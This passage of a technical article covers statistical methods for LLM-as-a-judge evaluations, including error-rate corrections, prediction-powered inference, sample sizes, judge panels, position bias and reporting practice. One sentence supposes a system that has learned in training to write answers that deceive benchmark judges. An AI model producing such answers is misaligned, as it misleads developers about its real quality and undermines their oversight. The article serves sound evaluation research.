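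true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.8, an observed rate of 58% is corrected to (0.58 + 0.8 − 1)/(0.8 + 0.8 − 1) = 63.3%. Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for LLM judges. The same arithmetic corrects for noisy rewards in reinforcement learning.

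The correction changes the size of the lead, but it can change the winner only if sensitivity and specificity differ. Suppose the judge is biased toward long answers and A writes longer ones, so that sensitivity is 0.9 and specificity is 0.7. If the systems were equally good, A would win 60% of the judge's comparisons. An observed win rate of 58% for A corresponds to a true rate of 46.7%, so B is better.

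The correction also costs precision. Its denominator, known as Youden's J, is 0.6 for the judge with both figures at 0.8. Dividing by 0.6 multiplies the sampling variance by 1/0.36, or 2.8. The developer must then add the uncertainty of the error rates themselves, which come from a limited number of pairs that people have also judged. The full formula is

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / J²

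Here p is the observed rate from n verdicts, θ is the corrected rate, q₁ is the sensitivity and q₀ the specificity. The human-labelled pairs consist of m₁ on which people prefer A and m₀ on which they prefer B. With 200 randomly chosen labelled pairs in addition to the 1,000 verdicts, the example gives:

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge verdicts | 58.0% | 54.9% to 61.1% |
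| Corrected, error rates known exactly | 63.3% | 58.2% to 68.4% |
| Corrected, error rates from the 200 labels | 63.3% | 52.8% to 73.9% |
| The 200 human labels alone | 63.3% | 56.7% to 70.0% |

The raw interval is the narrowest, but it does not contain the true rate. The 200 labels alone give a more precise estimate than the corrected judge verdicts, because the correction uses the labels only to estimate the judge's error rates and ignores how often people preferred A in them. More judge verdicts would hardly help, since even an unlimited number would leave the corrected interval at ±9.2 points.

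Lee and colleagues also found that none of seven judges on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat human labels alone, though Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest. For two evenly matched systems, their condition for beating human labels alone requires a sensitivity and specificity of about 0.85. GPT-4.1-mini met the condition on AlpacaEval, so whether the correction helps depends on the task as well as the judge.

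The correction removed most of the bias. With GPT-4.1-mini judging six Arena models, the 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials, but they were 18 to 27 points wide. The correction's main advantage is that the labels can come from other comparisons with a different true win rate. A developer could therefore label one set of comparisons and use it to correct many evaluations, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same.

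### When the error rates differ between systems

A judge may miss one system's mistakes more often than another's. Suppose it marks single answers as right or wrong, and systems A and B are each right 70% of the time. Its sensitivity is 0.8 for both, but its specificity is 0.8 for A and only 0.6 for B, whose wrong answers sound more convincing. The judge accepts 62% of A's answers and 68% of B's. If a developer measures the error rates on A's answers and applies them to both systems, the corrected accuracies are 70% and 80%, so the correction widens B's false lead from 6 points to 10.

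Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that sharing error rates multiplies the effect of such a mismatch by 1/J, so weak judges cause the largest distortions. The paper tests this on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam-style questions with known answers. Mistral Large judged the answers of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The table shows Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points, with 95% intervals:

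| Method | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw judge scores | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Corrected, shared error rates | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Corrected, separate error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |

In biology, the shared correction gave Qwen a 33-point lead, with an interval far from zero, although Gemma was ahead. The judge's J was only 0.09 on Gemma's answers, against 0.38 on Qwen's. Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed the false certainty, but it took twice as many labels and the resulting interval was too wide to be useful. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, also picked the wrong winner under the shared correction.

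Fiedler recommends estimating J for each system, along with an interval for the difference, before sharing any error rates. In biology, this check clearly warned against sharing. In mathematics, the interval included zero, yet correcting with shared error rates still produced a winner between two nearly identical models. Passing the check is therefore not enough to justify sharing, especially when the systems are close.

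The same risk arises when a developer reuses error rates from one pair of systems for another pair. It is greatest if one of the new systems has learned in training to write answers that deceive benchmark judges. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead builds the judge's error rates into a constrained maximum-likelihood estimate, and one version lets the judge's performance vary across kinds of output.

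### Combining many verdicts with a few labels

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) measures the judge's net error directly on the systems under comparison. Suppose people prefer A on 62% of the 200 labelled prompts, while the judge prefers A on 57% of them. The judge understates A's win rate by 5 points there, so the developer adds 5 points to the 58% from the other 1,000 prompts and gets 63%. A refinement, PPI++, gives the judge a weight λ:

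estimate = human rate on labelled prompts + λ × (judge rate on unlabelled prompts − judge rate on labelled prompts)

Setting λ to 1 gives the calculation above, and setting it to 0 gives the human rate alone. PPI++ uses the λ that minimizes the variance of the estimate, so a useless judge gets a weight near zero. For the judge with both figures at 0.8, the best weight is about 0.5, and the interval is ±5.6 points, compared with ±6.7 from the human labels alone.

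PPI++ was the most reliable method in Fiedler's tests, but it couldn't fully correct for the weak judge in biology. It identified the right winner but estimated Gemma's lead at 14.9 points, with an interval of 5.9 to 23.7 that excluded the true lead of 4.8. Because the judge provided so little information, the estimate depended mostly on the labelled questions, where Gemma's lead may have been larger by chance.

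The Rogan–Gladen correction requires stable error rates, while PPI requires labelled prompts that represent the rest. Lee and colleagues show that PPI is biased if the true win rate differs between the labelled and unlabelled prompts. A developer can prevent this by drawing the labelled prompts at random from the evaluation itself, so PPI++ is the better default when both systems' answers are available for labelling.

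*From Scores to Signs* (Sood, 2026) describes an estimator that can also use ties, grades and score differences. It replaces each judge signal with the probability that a trusted label would favour A given that signal, counting a tied label as half. It then averages these probabilities over all prompts. In the running example, the judge picks A on 58% of prompts. People prefer A in 87% of those cases and in 30% of the cases where the judge picks B, so the estimated win rate for A is 0.58 × 0.87 + 0.42 × 0.30, or about 63%.

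Sood suggests that the developer can save labels by fitting a symmetric curve, but this assumes that verdicts for A and for B are equally trustworthy. Verdicts for the stronger system are more often right, because it is better on more prompts. The judge in the example is right 80% of the time overall, so a symmetric rule would give 0.58 × 0.8 + 0.42 × 0.2 = 54.8%, which is further from the truth than the raw 58%. Fitting separate probabilities for the two verdicts avoids the problem.

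Sood's data illustrate the approach but don't test it thoroughly. They come from a public sample in which GPT-4.1-nano scored chatbot answers and GPT-5 supplied the trusted labels. The judge gave 61% of the labelled answers the same score, 0.85. Of 49 pairs of answers to the same prompt, it scored 23 as ties and was right on 22 of the other 26. But 18 of those 26 pairs included an answer from a deliberately unhelpful system, and the judge was right on four of the remaining eight.

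### How many human labels a judge can save

In the running example, adding 1,000 judge verdicts to the 200 human labels narrows the interval as much as 80 more human labels would. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) show in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that, even with unlimited verdicts, a method that removes the judge's bias can make each human label worth at most 1/(1 − r²) labels used without the judge. Here r is the correlation between the judge's scores and the true ones. In the example, r² is 0.34, so each label is worth at most about 1.5.

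Their main result is that this factor cannot exceed 2 if the judge is no more accurate than the system it evaluates. Such a judge can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most half, however many verdicts it gives. The result holds exactly for right-or-wrong verdicts and in a slightly weaker form for continuous scores.

Suppose a system answers 90 of 100 questions correctly. The judge grades it by comparing its answers with the judge's own, of which 85 are correct, and the two never miss the same question. The judge marks 25 of the system's answers as wrong, but 15 of those are the judge's own mistakes. The squared correlation (r²) between the judge's marks and the true marks is one third, so each human label is again worth 1.5 labels used without the judge.

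A judge that makes mistakes can reverse a ranking. Suppose the questions are yes-or-no and every system correctly answers every question the judge does. A better system then also gets right more of the questions the judge gets wrong, so it disagrees with the judge more often and scores lower. Even a judge that matches the true verdict 85% of the time can misstate a system's score by up to 15 points in either direction, so without further information, only a difference above 30 points guarantees that the higher-scoring system is better.

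In experiments on MMLU (a multiple-choice benchmark) and MT-Bench, Dorner and colleagues found that judges saved more than half of the labels only when leading models judged much weaker ones. A judge that sees a reference answer may be more accurate than the system it evaluates, in which case the limit doesn't apply. If the systems are evenly matched and the judge has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9, each human label would be worth 2.8 labels used without a judge.

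### Close systems need thousands of judgments

No estimator removes the need for a large sample when two systems are close. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a simple rule for the number of votes needed to detect a difference 90% of the time at the usual 5% significance level:

n ≈ 2.63/δ²

Here δ is the distance between the true win rate and 50%. A judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.8 shrinks that distance to 0.6 of its size, so the developer needs 2.8 times as many verdicts:

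| True win rate | Human votes needed | Judge verdicts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 66 | 183 |
| 60% | 263 | 731 |
| 55% | 1,052 | 2,922 |
| 52% | 6,575 | 18,264 |

The last column applies only if the judge's errors favour neither system. If they favour one, a larger sample makes the developer more confident in a biased result. Each verdict must also come from a different prompt, because repeated calls on the same prompt share most of their errors.

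Close pairs are common. Among 34 pairs of models with at least 200 decided votes on Chatbot Arena, six had win rates within 10 points of 50%, and the typical one needed about 500 votes to show a statistically significant difference. On BigCodeArena, where people compare programs after running them, 27 of 66 pairs were that close, and the median one needed about 1,360 votes. A result that isn't statistically significant therefore often means that the evaluation was too small to detect a difference between the systems.

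Lee suggests estimating δ from a pilot of 30 to 100 decided votes. If A wins 56% of 50 pilot votes, the rule gives a required sample of 731 votes. But 50 votes determine a win rate only to within about 14 percentage points, so the pilot can distinguish an easy comparison from a hard one but can't reliably estimate how many votes are needed.

Ties make close comparisons even harder. On Chatbot Arena, the median tie rate was 11.4% over all well-sampled pairs and 21.1% among close pairs. Dropping ties therefore makes an evaluation look more reliable than it is, especially where the result is least certain. For pairs at the 10th percentile of the margin, counting ties as half-wins raised Lee's estimate of the votes needed by about 60%, and counting them all against one model doubled the estimate.

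The 60% is probably too high, because the rule assumes that every vote is 0 or 1, and counting ties as half-votes lowers the variance. After correcting for this, both tie rules need the same total number of comparisons. A tie rate of 21% raises that total by about 27%, because tied votes don't show which system is better.

### Why nine judges are worth about two

A developer might hope to reduce errors by asking several different judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of nine models from seven families. Their task was to say how two sentences relate, for example whether the first implies or contradicts the second. Each of the three datasets had 1,000 items, and 100 people had labelled every item. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth depends on the average correlation φ between its members' errors:

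effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

With k = 9 judges and a correlation of 0.391 on the first dataset, the panel was worth only 9/4.13 = 2.18 independent votes, compared with 1.05 from repeatedly asking one Qwen3 judge. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise the panel's total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6 votes.

| Dataset | Panel majority | Best single judge | Predicted for independent judges |
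|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |

The prediction already allows for some items being harder than others. Even when all nine judges agreed on an MNLI item, they were wrong 9% of the time. More elaborate ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap to independent judges, even when they used the correct labels. The panel also provided only about as much information as two independent votes on RewardBench, so the problem isn't limited to questions about sentences.

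The comparison with the best judge is a little unfair, since a developer without labels doesn't know which judge that is. On MNLI, the average judge was right 67.5% of the time, so the panel beat a judge picked at random. But a developer with enough labels to identify the best judge may do better using it alone than paying for the other eight as well.

### How order effects change a ranking

Panels often give some judges more influence than others. One common method extends the Bradley–Terry model with a slope for each judge, which measures how strongly its preferences respond to differences in quality. Developers then give judges with low slopes less weight or drop them. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) shows that a judge can get a low slope merely because it favours answers shown in a particular position.

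Judging every pair in both orders doesn't fully correct for position bias, because averaging the two win rates still shrinks the apparent quality gap. When two answers are close in quality, leaving position out of the model multiplies the slope by about 1 − D², where D is the rate at which the judge picks the first of two equal answers minus the rate at which it picks the second. If a judge picks the first of two equal answers 90% of the time, D is 0.8, so the slope falls to about 36% of its true value and a quality gap of 0.4 appears to be about 0.15.

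Real judges followed this prediction closely. On prompts not used to estimate the position effects, the correlation between predicted and measured shrinkage on a log scale was 0.99 across 15 judges, excluding three whose slopes were zero under one or both models. One of the three, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, picked the first answer more than 99% of the time, and modelling position cannot recover information that a judge's verdicts don't contain.

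OSCAR estimates the systems' scores and the judges' biases together. For each comparison, the log-odds that the answer shown first wins are

slope × (score of first system − score of second system) + position shift + length effect + family effect

Each judge has its own slope and its own three biases. The family effect measures any preference for answers from the judge's own model family. A tie counts as half a win. The data must include the order in which the answers appeared, because a position shift can't be detected from a table of only winners and losers.

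Liu and colleagues applied the model to 65,208 verdicts from four datasets. Adding the position shift alone reduced the prediction error on new prompts by 14% to 23%, while length and family added little. On three of the four datasets, adding the shift also changed which three judges had the lowest slopes. On MT-Bench, the model without position ranked claude-v1 first. With position, it ranked GPT-4 first, and the order of all six systems matched the order from human votes. A position shift can change the ranking when some systems appear in the favoured slot more often than others. However, the human evidence is limited to one swap at the top of a six-system ranking and a slight improvement in predicting individual human votes.

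OSCAR's intervals also treat all verdicts on one prompt as a cluster, since those verdicts depend on the same answers. In simulations, its 95% intervals contained the true win probability 94.4% to 95.2% of the time. Treating every verdict as independent lowered this coverage to about 83%. Leaving the biases out of the model lowered it further, to 55% with 1,000 verdicts and 36% with 10,000, because more data narrowed the intervals around the wrong value. The simulated judges had exactly the kinds of bias that OSCAR models, so the intervals may be less accurate with real judges.

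Some biases still cannot be separated from quality. If all the systems and judges come from two model families, the judges' bias towards their own family can look the same as a real difference in quality between the families. Adding a judge from a third family makes it possible to tell the two apart. The effect of response length, however, cannot be separated from quality using the verdicts alone.

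A ranking also assumes that one scale can describe the verdicts. Huang, Sun and Yang (2026), in *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, reword each prompt several times and, before fitting the ranking, discard the versions whose verdicts contain too many cycles. The remaining verdicts are more coherent, but the discarded prompts may be those on which the systems are closest. A developer who uses the filter should therefore report how many prompts it removed.

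### What an evaluation report should state

Fiedler gives a checklist for reporting corrected scores. Together with the points on order, ties and panels, it suggests that a report should include:

- The judge model and version, its full prompt and settings, and the source of the evaluation prompts.
- The order policy: random order, both orders or a fixed order, and what happened to pairs on which the two orders disagreed.
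- The tie rule and the number of ties.
- The number of separate prompts, the number of verdicts per prompt and, for a panel, the correlation between the judges' errors.
- The judge's sensitivity and specificity for each system or pair of systems, with intervals, and who supplied the labels.
- The raw win rate next to the corrected one, the name of the correction, and whether the systems shared the same error rates.
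- An interval for the difference between the systems that accounts for the choice of prompts, repeated verdicts on the same prompt and the limited number of human labels. If it includes a tie, the report should give the smallest difference the evaluation could reliably have detected.
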